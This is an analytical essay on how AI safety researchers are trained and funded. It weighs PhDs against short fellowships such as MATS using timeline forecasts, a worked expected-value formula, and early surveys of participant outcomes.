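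PhD students also had smaller sources of funding. Between January and June 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund made at least six grants to PhD students working on AI safety or governance, totaling about $97,000. The largest was $63,259 and the smallest $3,950, so most were supplements to other funding. The Future of Life Institute continued its own, smaller fellowships. Many of the applicants Cotra assessed after FTX collapsed were academics with their own research groups. Professors also received grants, and they often pay doctoral students out of such grants, so some of the money probably reached PhD students.

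Open Philanthropy's PhD program had given students a small community and had not required them to lack other funding. When it ended, a student with a place at Berkeley and a university stipend lost the chance to win its prestigious award, but a student with a place and no stipend could still apply to Open Philanthropy for support.

### The part that timelines played

There is little evidence that changing AI timelines caused the fellowship to end. On a page of suggested research topics for applicants, Open Philanthropy saw a reasonable chance that AI much more capable than any human would arrive "in the next few decades", which is consistent with expecting a long wait. The page lists Anthropic, founded in 2021, among the groups working on alignment, so the passage was still in use near the end of the program.

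Open Philanthropy's statement about graduate study is stronger evidence. It came a year after ChatGPT's release, when many people in the field were revising their forecasts. If the funder had given up on the AI fellowship because doctorates took too long, reaffirming its support for funding them would be odd. It could have thought that machine learning PhDs took too long and law degrees did not, but nothing it published suggests so.

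The early case for MATS also left out timelines. SERI did not mention them in its 2021 announcement. In its theory of change for the summer of 2022, SERI gave six reasons for the program's design, mostly about mentors and the obstacles that keep capable people out, such as a lack of contacts or savings. SERI did believe that working individually with a mentor was the "best and quickest" way to learn alignment theory, but people can want to learn quickly for many reasons, and SERI did not mention a date.

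The clearest connection comes from a reply that MATS posted in May 2023. MATS wrote that since the summer of 2022 it had been trying to "parallelize" the field as far as was prudent, by getting many people to work on different problems at once. If transformative AI were a long way off, slower research in which each project built on the last would be wiser, because growing a field quickly has risks. MATS thought its goals had become more important as timelines shortened, but its managers had not changed their own forecasts much, because these were already fairly short. On this account, short timelines were among the reasons for expanding MATS, but the change in forecasts after ChatGPT was not.

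Many newcomers were in a hurry too. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, an essay from 2023, describes people who enter the field, come to believe in short timelines and immediately drop everything for projects that might produce results quickly. According to the essay, probably few of them had the experience to contribute much. Its existence suggests that forecasts were affecting what applicants wanted, and therefore the demand for places at programs like MATS, even where funders did not mention forecasts.

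Some influential people, however, wanted the field to grow more slowly. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes a 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" because it would lower the quality of the field, and criticises grantmakers for sometimes deliberately holding back young organisations. In May 2023, MATS responded to similar concerns that it was training more people than there were jobs for, and that some would end up making AI more capable. MATS replied that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, and that one more typical fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. That ratio is a guess, but it shows that the program was willing to accept some harm to grow quickly.

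## The argument from short timelines and the dispute over PhDs

From 2023, people in AI safety argued about whether short timelines were a reason to skip a PhD, mostly in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The answer depends on how many years a newcomer can expect to have before transformative AI arrives, and on how much a PhD would improve their research.

### How the forecasts changed

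In a June 2024 talk, *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, Ryan Kidd said that 2050 had been a common forecast for AGI for many years. By then, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2031. Kidd has a PhD in physics, was one of five people in the first MATS trial, and now runs MATS with Christian Smith. Alex Lawsen quoted an earlier Metaculus figure in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), and Kidd gave a later one in a Cognitive Revolution interview, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026).

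| Date of forecast | Forecast | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2021 | Common guess, as Kidd recalls it | 2050 | 29 |
| January 2023 | Metaculus, probably for weak AGI | July 2027 | 4.5 |
| June 2024 | Metaculus, strong AGI | September 2031 | 7.3 |
| January 2026 | Metaculus, strong AGI | mid-2033 | 7.5 |

To count as strong AGI on Metaculus, a system has to assemble a model car, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can ask it anything. The 2027 date probably comes from a separate Metaculus question about a weaker form of AGI, so the later dates below it don't mean that forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2023.

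The big change in the forecast came before June 2024. Between then and January 2026, the forecast date for strong AGI moved almost two years later, slightly more than the time that had passed, so the number of years remaining hardly changed. Someone who came to favor short fellowships more during that period may have had good reasons, but this forecast had not shortened.

Other forecasts were shorter. In the January interview, Kidd cited a new model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which gave 2030–2032 depending on the definition of AGI. He also cited an average of several forecasting platforms, which gave 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2026 numbers imply a median around the middle of 2031 if the probability is spread evenly within each presidential term. But a combination of published forecasts that Kidd showed in 2024 gave some time after 2040. Forecasts from January 2026 don't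 account for AI progress later that year, so they may already be too long.

### From short timelines to short programs

People rarely set out the argument against PhDs in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Safety research does most of its good if people do it before transformative AI arrives.
2. Transformative AI will probably arrive within several years.
3. A PhD takes three to seven years, and students do much less useful safety research in that time than they could in a job.
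4. A short fellowship prepares people well enough that the extra skill from a PhD doesn't make up for the lost years.
5. So newcomers should usually do a short fellowship and then start work, and funders should pay for fellowships instead of PhDs.

Forecasts are evidence only for the claim that AI will arrive soon. Comparing PhDs with short mentored programs requires separate evidence, and most of the disagreement is about that comparison.

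*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* relies little on short timelines. It mentions them in only one of its six reasons, that a PhD locks students in for three to seven years, which it says is especially long if AI might come soon. The other five reasons would still apply if AGI were fifty years away: most academic papers have no effect on the world, academics can't see which problems are urgent inside AI companies, and PhD students tend to be unhappy, lack computing power and access to the best models, and wait months or years to find out whether a project worked.

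Lawsen argues that if AGI comes soon, it will probably be because something like today's best models was scaled up, and such models are harder to work on at a university than at a company. One reply under *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* calls academics' lack of computing power a medium-sized problem. They can show that an idea works on a small model, but then someone with a bigger budget has to like it enough to try it on a large one. This is less of a problem for research on interpretability or benchmarks.

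Kidd's case for MATS is also about speed. Commenting on an outside evaluation of the program, Kidd wrote that MATS emphasises "acceleration over conversion", meaning that it mainly speeds up people already heading into the field. Kidd's reasons were that producing a researcher takes a long time, has a high drop-out rate, and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. A 2023 interview with Kidd on The AGI Show was titled *Accelerated training to become an AI safety researcher*.

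Kidd's explanation suggests that MATS does less than compress a PhD. If it takes a long time to produce a researcher, a program of a few months can shorten only part of the process. MATS also chooses applicants with this in mind. In February 2026, Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that MATS picks the people it can move fastest into leading research or building the field, rather than the people whose prospects it would improve most. For some fellows, MATS adds to long training they already have. About 15% have a PhD, and Kidd finds that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average.

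In the January 2026 interview, Kidd also said that MATS prepares for a median AGI arrival date of about 2033 but takes seriously a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. Kidd advised people to "front load your concern", or give extra weight to the early scenarios, because AGI might be more dangerous the sooner it comes, since there would be less time for technical research and for governments to act.

In the same interview, Kidd nevertheless called staying in academia through a PhD a strong option for many people. A month later on Into AI Safety, Kidd told listeners who wanted to enter the field to "stop anchoring on timelines". Some people have the experience to contribute before 2027, but many more don't. Kidd thinks those who don't should prepare for scenarios in which AGI comes later, and nearly eight years is enough time for a PhD.

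These positions are compatible if different people prepare for different scenarios. An experienced engineer gives up a lot by studying until 2031, but an undergraduate who could do little useful research before 2028 gives up much less, even if AGI arrives that year.

### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that transformative AI arrives in 3 years with probability 0.5, in 8 years with probability 0.3 and in 20 years with probability 0.2, and that research done after it arrives has no value. A newcomer can do a half-year fellowship or a five-year PhD.

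| Years until transformative AI | Probability | Years of work after the fellowship | Years of work after the PhD | Years spent in the PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | 7.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The fellowship leaves 7.4 expected years of work, and the PhD leaves 3.9. PhD students also do research, however. If a year of the PhD is worth half a normal working year, the PhD's total rises by 2.0 years to 5.9.

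A PhD presumably makes people better at research. If each year after the PhD is worth *m* years of work by the same person after a fellowship, the PhD yields more work when 3.9*m* + 2.0 is greater than 7.4, which means *m* must be more than about 1.4.

In general, the threshold is:

*m* = (E[max(T − s, 0)] − w × E[min(T, d)]) ÷ E[max(T − d, 0)]

T is the number of years until transformative AI, s and d are the lengths of the fellowship and the PhD, and w is the value of a year in the PhD compared with a normal working year. E is the probability-weighted average.

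A forecast of shorter timelines raises the threshold for *m*. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the fellowship leaves 4.1 expected years. The PhD leaves 1.2 expected years after graduation, and the years spent on it count for another 1.7, so *m* has to be more than 2.0 for the PhD to be the better choice.

The result depends heavily on the probability given to long timelines. In the original example, 3.0 of the 3.9 expected years after graduation come from the 20-year scenario, which has a probability of 0.2. In the shorter forecast, moving the 5% probability from 20 years to 8 years raises the threshold from 2.0 to 3.0 but leaves the median at 3 years. So two people can agree on the median and reasonably disagree about PhDs.

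### What the formula leaves out

The threshold also changes a lot with assumptions that have nothing to do with forecasts.

| Change to the example | Original forecast | Shorter forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Years inside the PhD are worth nothing | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Years inside the PhD are worth as much as normal working years | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The first two years of work after the fellowship are also worth half | 1.1 | 1.2 |
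| The student leaves after two years if AI is one year away | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Work is worth 10% more for each year earlier | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Work is worth 20% more for each year earlier | 2.3 | 4.2 |

The argument from short timelines depends heavily on how useful the years spent in a PhD are. Lawsen says it is badly wrong to treat a PhD as a delay in which the student does no work, and compares it to an entry-level research job, although American students often spend a year or two taking classes first. Lawsen cites Collin Burns, among others, who published a notable paper in the second year of a PhD. The topic also matters a lot. A commenter on the essay by Gleave and colleagues thinks students who work on AI safety throughout, such as Stephen Casper, lose little time. Another commenter, who has a PhD in cognitive psychology and cognitive neuroscience, thinks anyone studying something else would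 waste most of the five years.

The formula also overstates the fellowship's advantage by counting every year after it as fully productive. Lawsen pointed out that a PhD replaces the most junior years of a career, when people on any path spend much of their time learning. If the first two years of work after the fellowship are worth only half as much, the threshold falls to about 1.1.

The most serious objection came from a commenter on Lawsen's essay, who argued that early work can be worth much more than late work because one more person makes a bigger difference while a growing field is still small. The commenter reasoned that if the field is still growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrives, a year spent growing the field is worth 10–20% more for each year earlier it happens, and an extra year now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years. Growth of 10–20% a year compounds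 to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so a factor of 10 would require faster growth, which the commenter also expected in the near term. Research projects also build on one another, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than 10 people working for ten.

Lawsen agreed that this mattered but listed several counterarguments. Work done just before AGI can be based on a much better idea of what AGI will look like. Some work will still be useful after AGI, especially if a forecasting site's definition of AGI is easy to meet. Research leads may also become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are junior and need direction.

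The example doesn't include researchers training other researchers. A person who finishes a fellowship in 2027 can start mentoring years before someone who finishes a PhD in 2032, but the PhD graduate may be able to supervise more people or supervise them better. The real threshold could be higher or lower than the one in the table, depending on which effect is larger.

### Personal fit

Lawsen, who was advising people on careers at 80,000 Hours when the essay appeared, thought that newcomers were paying too much attention to median forecasts. In January 2023 Metaculus users gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Leaving out the 9%, Lawsen calculated a 45% chance (41/91) that AGI was more than six years away. A six-year delay would therefore be worth it if it multiplied a person's impact by a bit more than two.

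This is a rougher version of the formula because it uses the chance that any time is left and ignores how much. In the worked example, the shortcut gives a threshold of 2.0, close to the 1.9 from counting years and assuming the PhD itself is worth nothing. But for the shorter forecast it gives 5, while counting years gives 3.4.

Lawsen didn't trust the Metaculus numbers either, and thought more uncertainty should spread the probability over more years. The essay concedes that this gives more weight to very early dates as well as late ones. But Lawsen thought it mattered much more how much direction and support the supervisor gives, how closely the group works together, and whether the job the student wants requires the degree. People whose chosen career requires a PhD end up in a different career if they skip it, rather than in the same one six years sooner.

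A commenter with short timelines thought this didn't support the essay's title. The commenter agreed that Lawsen had shown personal fit matters a lot, but argued that shorter timelines raise the bar for it, so some people for whom a PhD used to be narrowly the best choice should now do something else. The commenter who wrote about growth in the field thought that a change in someone's median AGI timeline from 25 years to 20 would barely matter, but that the probability of AGI within 10 years could matter a great deal.

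The worked example partly supports both of them. The shorter forecast raises the threshold from 1.4 to 2.0, which would change the answer for anyone whose PhD would make them 1.7 times as productive. Lawsen is right if *m* is far outside that range for most people, say 0.8 with a neglectful supervisor and 4 with an excellent one. Nobody in the exchange tried to estimate how much *m* varies. Gleave and colleagues also believe it varies a lot, and write that the best option on one career path is usually much better than the typical option on the others.

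### Applying without committing

Bilal Chughtai wrote *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) for junior researchers who had finished a program such as MATS or ARENA and didn't know what to do next. Chughtai took no strong position on whether they should do a PhD if they had other good options. Applying, however, takes a few days to a few weeks of work and costs about $80 per university. Someone who applied in December 2024 could wait until September 2025 to decide, by which time their views on AI might have changed considerably.

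Chughtai also argued that a PhD doesn't lock anyone in for six years, since a student whose timelines shorten can leave. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* seems to say the opposite, though its author did leave, having resolved before starting to reconsider the decision later. They disagree mainly about how easily people leave. The former student thinks that many who should quit don't, because quitting feels like failure. Chughtai warns that quitting may upset the supervisor and could harm the wider safety community.

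The option to leave has only a little value in the example. If transformative AI is 3 years away and the student recognises this after 2, leaving gains one year of full-time work. That lowers the threshold from 1.4 to 1.3, or from 2.0 to 1.7 under the shorter forecast. The student also has to recognise this in time. Lawsen noted that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, but that it is too late for someone whose timelines shorten because AGI has just arrived.

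The comments on Chughtai's essay were mostly about whether applying takes little work. One reader, who had assumed that PhDs take too long and provide too little computing power, now wanted to apply but had about two weeks to do it. Estimates from ChatGPT and Claude put a single application at 37 to 59 hours of work over four to six weeks. Other commenters thought this was far too high, and one had been admitted to a machine learning PhD after two weeks of preparation. The reader decided to apply and soon had promises for two of the three recommendation letters. Another commenter pointed out that studying in the US is one of the easiest ways for foreigners to get long-term permission to work there.

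### Training research leads

Gleave and colleagues reply that a PhD is usually the best training available for people who want to become research leads, mainly because of the feedback it provides. Testing a research idea can take six months, so someone working alone learns whether their judgement was right about twice a year. An experienced supervisor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising and explain why, so a student who proposes ideas every week gets feedback every week. In three to five years, a student also has time to try at least two ambitious research agendas.

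The essay compares PhDs with two alternatives. Independent researchers usually have no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Engineers and other contributors at AI companies or nonprofits learn to carry out projects quickly, but someone else usually chooses the projects. Gleave concedes that a PhD does little to teach students whether a result matters for safety, and recommends safety workshops or internships to make up for this.

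The essay doesn't include short fellowships among the alternatives, which is an important gap because a MATS fellow has a mentor and may see them every week. The difference from a PhD is how long the mentoring lasts. A fellow who spends three months on one project learns how one idea turned out and has little time to come up with a second. One commenter suggested that the popularity of MATS showed how many researchers were willing to mentor. Another replied that its mentoring is frequent but brief, and that developing good research taste probably takes years. The first commenter agreed that MATS wasn't a replacement for a PhD, but thought many mentors would happily continue after the program.

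Kidd's view is close to Gleave's. On *Into AI Safety*, Kidd said that the main way to develop research taste is to come up with and test more hypotheses, and that the literature has no solid method for teaching it. Both points favour a longer apprenticeship, although the MATS extension provides some of the extra time.

The essay accounts for timelines mainly by subtracting five years of training from the time left, so a PhD looks much better if transformative AI is ten years away than if it is five. One commenter objected that people confuse AI arriving *in* ten years with AI arriving *within* ten years. The commenter argued that if there is a 50% chance that it arrives within ten years, it could also arrive next year, so people should probably start research as soon as possible.

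The commenter is right about the confusion, but it doesn't weaken Gleave's conclusion much. Suppose the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, with a 50% chance within ten years. A five-year PhD then leaves about 10.2 expected years of work, and a half-year fellowship about 13.9. If years inside the PhD are worth half, the threshold is only about 1.2, because a constant yearly chance leaves a lot of probability on late dates. Another commenter replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. A few researchers produce most of the valuable work, so a PhD could plausibly triple the quality of someone's research, and it might then be better to do that research for half the time. Tripling the quality would make the PhD the better choice under both forecasts in the example, but that figure is a guess, and no one in the discussion offered evidence for it.

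Other commenters doubted that PhDs improve people's research at all. One thought many PhD programs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, and almost any other job would be better preparation than working under a supervisor who lacked integrity. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors but thought even an ordinary PhD teaches useful habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating an experiment several times and reporting confidence intervals. In Gleave's experience, these habits are often missing from safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced mentor.

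The strongest alternative to a PhD may be a job. One commenter predicted that industry labs would train many more alignment researchers than universities, and thought that five years as a research engineer was at least as good as most PhDs for learning research. Someone who had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree described being mentored by a manager and having time to explore their own ideas, but warned that this was unusual. A job also involves no delay, so a PhD has to be better than a job by at least as much as it has to be better than a fellowship. But most newcomers can't get these jobs straight away, which is one reason they apply for fellowships.

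Timelines may not be the main reason people avoid PhDs. One commenter reported that almost everyone they knew who had decided against a PhD had done so for personal reasons, with timelines as an additional reason. These acquaintances expected to be depressed and badly paid, and thought the best programs were too hard to get into. This is only one person's account of their acquaintances, but *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also gives mostly reasons unrelated to timelines.

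### Which replies matter to funders

Students can use personal fit to decide which offer to accept. Funders can look for it when they choose applicants, but they also have to decide how many PhDs to support, which was the question Lawsen's first critic raised. Lawsen replied that working out what share of the community should be doing what is usually a poor way to allocate talent, but admitted to not having argued for this. Funders with a fixed budget still divide it between PhDs and fellowships, whether or not they have worked out an ideal split. The idea of raising the bar is more useful to them because, as timelines shorten, they could fund fewer PhDs and reserve them for the best matches of student and supervisor.

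Chughtai's advice is almost entirely for individuals. If every MATS graduate applied for a PhD, the number of places would stay the same, although safety-minded students might take some from people with no interest in safety. The option to leave is a little more relevant to funders than the rest of the advice, because they can usually stop paying students who quit. But funders can't rely on students to quit at the right time, and may not know the right time themselves.

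Gleave's argument applies to funders if the field is short of research leads and PhDs produce more of them than the alternatives. Paying for PhDs can also add to the supply of mentors instead of competing for it, an advantage the essay doesn't mention. In its early years MATS was limited mainly by mentors' time, and most of the professors who teach PhD students would never have mentored there. One commenter called academia the only system that could train high-quality researchers at scale over the next few years, and described MATS as impressive but tiny. The same commenter worried that many of the professors willing to supervise safety students were leaving for companies.

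Funders also have to consider cost, which the formula leaves out. One of Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowships cost about as much as six places at MATS. In the original example, six MATS fellows would together have about 44 expected years of work, and a single PhD graduate would need an *m* of about 11 to match them.

That figure is unfair to PhDs in some ways. A PhD fellowship pays for years of research, whereas MATS fellows need other funding once they finish. MATS would also need enough mentors and good applicants for the six extra places. More importantly, a funder often doesn't have to pay the full cost of a PhD. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to PhD students in early 2022, mostly supplements, averaged about $16,000, less than half the cost of a MATS place. Cost is therefore a good argument against paying for a whole PhD that a university would have funded, but a much weaker one against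 helping PhD students who work on safety.

Kidd's 2024 talk includes an argument for adding many more people to the field. If making AI safe is as hard as the Apollo program was, it might take around 90,000 scientists and engineers, and the field was growing by only 28% a year. Kidd didn't fully accept the comparison, but anyone who does has a reason to prefer programs that can expand quickly. The new people would still need research leads to direct them, so the case for training leads gets stronger as short programs expand.

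Unlike a student, who has to choose one path, a funder can support people on both. In 2026 it could pay for fellowships for people who might contribute before 2028 and PhDs for people who would be ready in the early 2030s, as Kidd's advice to newcomers implies. How much to spend on each depends on the timeline forecast and on how much a PhD adds, but the essays and their comments contain only guesses about what a PhD adds.

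## The first measurements of what fellows achieved, 2023 to 2024

While people debated the value of a PhD, the short programs began publishing figures on their own participants. MATS reviewed its cohorts and surveyed its alumni. Two programs that took people at an earlier stage tried to count how many went on to work in AI safety. The samples were small, and much larger datasets followed in 2025 and 2026. Most of the early figures come from the programs, which depended on donors and had an interest in reporting good results.

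### The summer 2023 cohort

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) describes a cohort of 60 fellows chosen from 461 applicants. Fellows filled in surveys at the beginning and end of the eight-week research phase, and mentors rated the fellows. Thirteen percent of the fellows already had a PhD and another 10% were working on one. Only about 30% were students of any kind, although a few months earlier MATS had described its typical fellow as a master's or doctoral student.

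MATS asked fellows what they would have done that summer without the program, and they could choose several answers. Half would have done research on their own, 46% would have studied on their own and 41% would have worked at a tech company. Thirteen, ten of them students, expected to do research with a mentor somewhere else, so most fellows would have spent the summer without a mentor. One fellow would have continued a PhD thesis in pure mathematics, and another would have worked remotely with the same mentor. These answers cover only one summer, but comparing MATS with a PhD requires knowing what fellows would have done over the next five years.

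An optional survey asked fellows how usefully they would have spent that other summer. Of the 17 who answered, nine chose "somewhat less usefully" and eight chose "much less usefully". That is a good sign, but 43 fellows didn't answer, and people who have just given up a summer for something may be reluctant to call it a waste.

Fellows rated their gain in technical skills, compared with the summer they would otherwise have had, at an average of 7.2 out of 10, and their gain in the ability to explain how their research would reduce risk at 5.9. They gave both ratings from memory at the end, whereas MATS measured their knowledge of the field's main research agendas at the start and end of the research phase. That knowledge rose by 1.75 points on a ten-point scale. Three quarters of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end, a larger share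 than at the start.

### The dispute over mentors' ratings

MATS highlighted in the review's summary that mentors rated their enthusiasm for a fellow's research continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of fellows. A commenter objected that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result looked more like 6% of fellows failing than 94% succeeding, and asked how many had received a 9 or 10.

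MATS replied that 18% had received a 10 and 28% a 9. It also gave the wording of the scale, on which 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if the research stopped, 5 meant they were on the fence, and 1 meant they would be fine with it stopping. On that wording, a 7 is clearly positive. A critic answered that people tend to give inflated scores whatever the wording, and pointed to the standard method of scoring customer surveys, which counts only 9s and 10s as favourable. Then a MATS mentor wrote that they had given "a bunch of 7s and 8s" to people they were excited about, and had felt bad giving anything higher unless the fellow obviously deserved it. That shifted the critic's view somewhat. The critic thought 46% of fellows receiving a 9 or 10 was a pretty good outcome, but that the summary seemed written to oversell it.

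Both sides had a point, and the exchange shows that one mentor's 8 could mean the same as another's 10. Rocket and colleagues had already warned that mentors apply different standards and that some hadn't responded. The average, 8.1, doesn't require a cut-off but has the same problem. Mentors also had some stake in the answer, since they had picked these fellows and often wanted them to continue the mentor's own research.

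After the exchange, MATS added the mentors' ratings of specific skills, which it had left out to keep the review short. These ratings are more relevant to whether a short program can train research leads. The average rating for research taste was 7.1. MATS defined 10 as someone who could lead a research team, 7 as someone who can typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and 5 as someone who notices being stuck but can't necessarily see a better direction. If mentors took these definitions literally, the typical fellow was already a fairly independent researcher after two months. But mentors didn't rate the fellows on arrival, and nearly a quarter of the cohort had a PhD or were doing one, so the score may mostly reflect skill the fellows already had.

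In the same review, MATS also expected that some fellows were unlikely ever to do alignment research good enough to justify mentoring them, though it did not say how many. It thought better application questions could have identified them, and it planned to select applicants more strictly, partly by testing their software engineering skills.

Another commenter thought averages were the wrong measure and asked which research and fellows MATS was most excited about, because the best one to three projects and one to five fellows were probably responsible for most of the program's impact. MATS agreed that this was plausible for the fellows, but said it could not judge their careers until 3 to 12 months after the program. If it is true, about 8% of the cohort accounts for most of the benefit, and a donor could learn little about whether the money was well spent from surveying the other 92%.

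The two sides also disagreed a little about what to examine in the meantime. MATS expected to do more good through its fellows' later careers than through their summer work, and some mentors played down results and encouraged fellows to change projects often, to develop their research taste. The commenter agreed that careers mattered more but thought original work during the program was still a strong sign of promise, except when the mentor had supplied a ready-made project, because a fellow might then produce a good paper without having learned to choose a problem.

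### The winter cohort and its extension

MATS repeated the exercise with 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24. This time fellows rated their own skills before and after the program, and mentors rated them halfway through.

| Skill | Mentors' average, summer 2023 | Mentors' average, winter 2023–24 | Change in fellows' own rating, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | 7.0 | 7.4 | +1.5 |
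| Knowledge of the field | 6.7 | 6.9 | +1.9 |
| Research taste | 7.1 | 7.2 | +1.4 |

The right-hand column is the closest these reviews come to measuring learning. The fellows rated their own gains, which were modest, as one would expect after ten weeks. Mentors' support for the fellows continuing their research again averaged 8.1.

Mentors also judged what each fellow could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Of the 56 fellows assessed, mentors thought 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team and 9 could found a safety research organisation. These answers are more useful than marks out of ten because they can be checked.

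The same cohort's extension, which ran from April to July 2024 with 36 fellows, provided a partial check. The fellows had started their projects that January. MATS surveyed 16 of them at the end, mostly people based in London, and 18 about five months later. Three quarters had released their results in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS says in one place that 57% of the whole group had a paper accepted, and in another that 57% of those who had released something did, which would be 43% of the group.

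Jobs were harder to get. Most fellows were aiming to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. One person did join a lab, in a technical job that didn't involve safety. Of the 18 people in the later survey, 11 were working full-time on AI safety, 4 were doing some safety-related work and 3 were unemployed. Six were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs and one had co-founded Decode Research, a new safety organisation.

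This falls well short of what one might expect, given that mentors thought 41% of the cohort could get an offer from a lab's safety team. The comparison is loose, though, because mentors were judging what fellows could do, not what they would do, and any fellow a lab hired straight after the main program would have had no reason to take the extension. In the survey at the end, most fellows worried about their technical readiness, and some mentioned that top labs ask for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering experience, which six months at MATS cannot provide.

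It is difficult to say what the extra months added. Nearly all the fellows had joined the extension because they felt they had only just built momentum by the end of the ten weeks and were still far from publishable results. Many said the extension was the only part of the program in which they produced work that outsiders could easily evaluate. Their mentors spent less time with them, and the research managers made up some of the difference. But the fellows were evenly split on whether they had fallen short of, met or exceeded their own goals.

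MATS had no comparison group either. It admitted people to the extension based on their mentor's endorsement, their research plan and their success in getting outside funding, and turned down about a quarter of applicants.

The outside funding decisions are among the few judgements in these studies that didn't come from fellows, mentors or MATS staff. The Long-Term Future Fund supported 30 of the 42 winter fellows who applied to it for extension funding. These decisions are also an imperfect test of quality, because MATS had designed the research plan around the fund's application form and one of the fund's grantmakers had run a workshop for the fellows.

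### Where alumni were working in 2024

In early and mid-2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. One fifth had a PhD. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

That total is uncertain because 54% of alumni did not reply. Seventy-two replies at 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer surveys about it. Independent research is also a broad category, which can include both someone with a grant and an established agenda and someone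 between jobs who is finishing a project. After years of applying for safety jobs, one alumnus wrote that living on short-term grants had become too stressful.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% of respondents had produced. LessWrong has no peer review before publication, so the 68% figure measures activity better than quality.

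In a MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. Ten percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months, while 8% thought it had made the work much better. Over half (54%) had applied for a job and got past the first round. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Only 8% thought MATS hadn't helped them in hiring. Half said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise.

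Some alumni described bigger effects. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. Alumni also started two other organisations, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. If most of the value does come from a few people, these cases may matter more than any of the percentages, but the claims about what would have happened without MATS are the founders' own guesses.

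MATS also asked alumni about harm from the program. One would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another had slightly damaged their relationship with their PhD supervisor by taking time away for unrelated work. One left feeling out of place in the field. Another was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which could be considered a success for MATS or a loss to academia, depending on the value placed on a PhD.

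Three alumni had moved into work on AI capabilities. Two were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the initial large-scale training of its models, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third was working through an incubator to help startups meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't fit the category well. MATS originally reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person in 72. Of the five people originally counted, two had not finished the program by the cut-off date and two had answered too late for the analysis. Including the two late respondents gives 3 in 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considered this misleading because it had excluded other alumni who also answered late.

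All of these percentages are low, but they don't show how many fellows went to work for frontier labs. MATS told a reader that people on labs' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category. Someone who thinks any work at such a company speeds up AI would want to count them separately. In a comment on its winter review, MATS reported that mentors had rated the median fellow's motivation to reduce AI risk at 8 out of 10, but it shared the concern that well-meaning young researchers might change their values after joining a lab. It planned a workshop on safety culture at labs for the following summer.

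### Counting everyone who took part

Surveys of alumni miss the people who don't reply. BlueDot Impact, which now runs the Cambridge course that supplied the first MATS fellows, partly avoided this problem by also searching online for all 342 people it had accepted onto the 2022 alignment course. Its staff judged from the applications that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. About two years later, they concluded from the search and a survey that 123 (37%) were working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

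The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people in the field, which would be very cheap if the course had caused the whole increase.

The BlueDot course almost certainly wasn't the reason all 105 people entered AI safety. In their applications, 85 had said they wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans to do so, and BlueDot claimed only to have sped up their entry. The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, and the staff believed most of them would not have entered the field without the course. Counting only these 20, the course cost about £7,500 per person. Even that figure depends on the staff's reading of old applications and survey answers.

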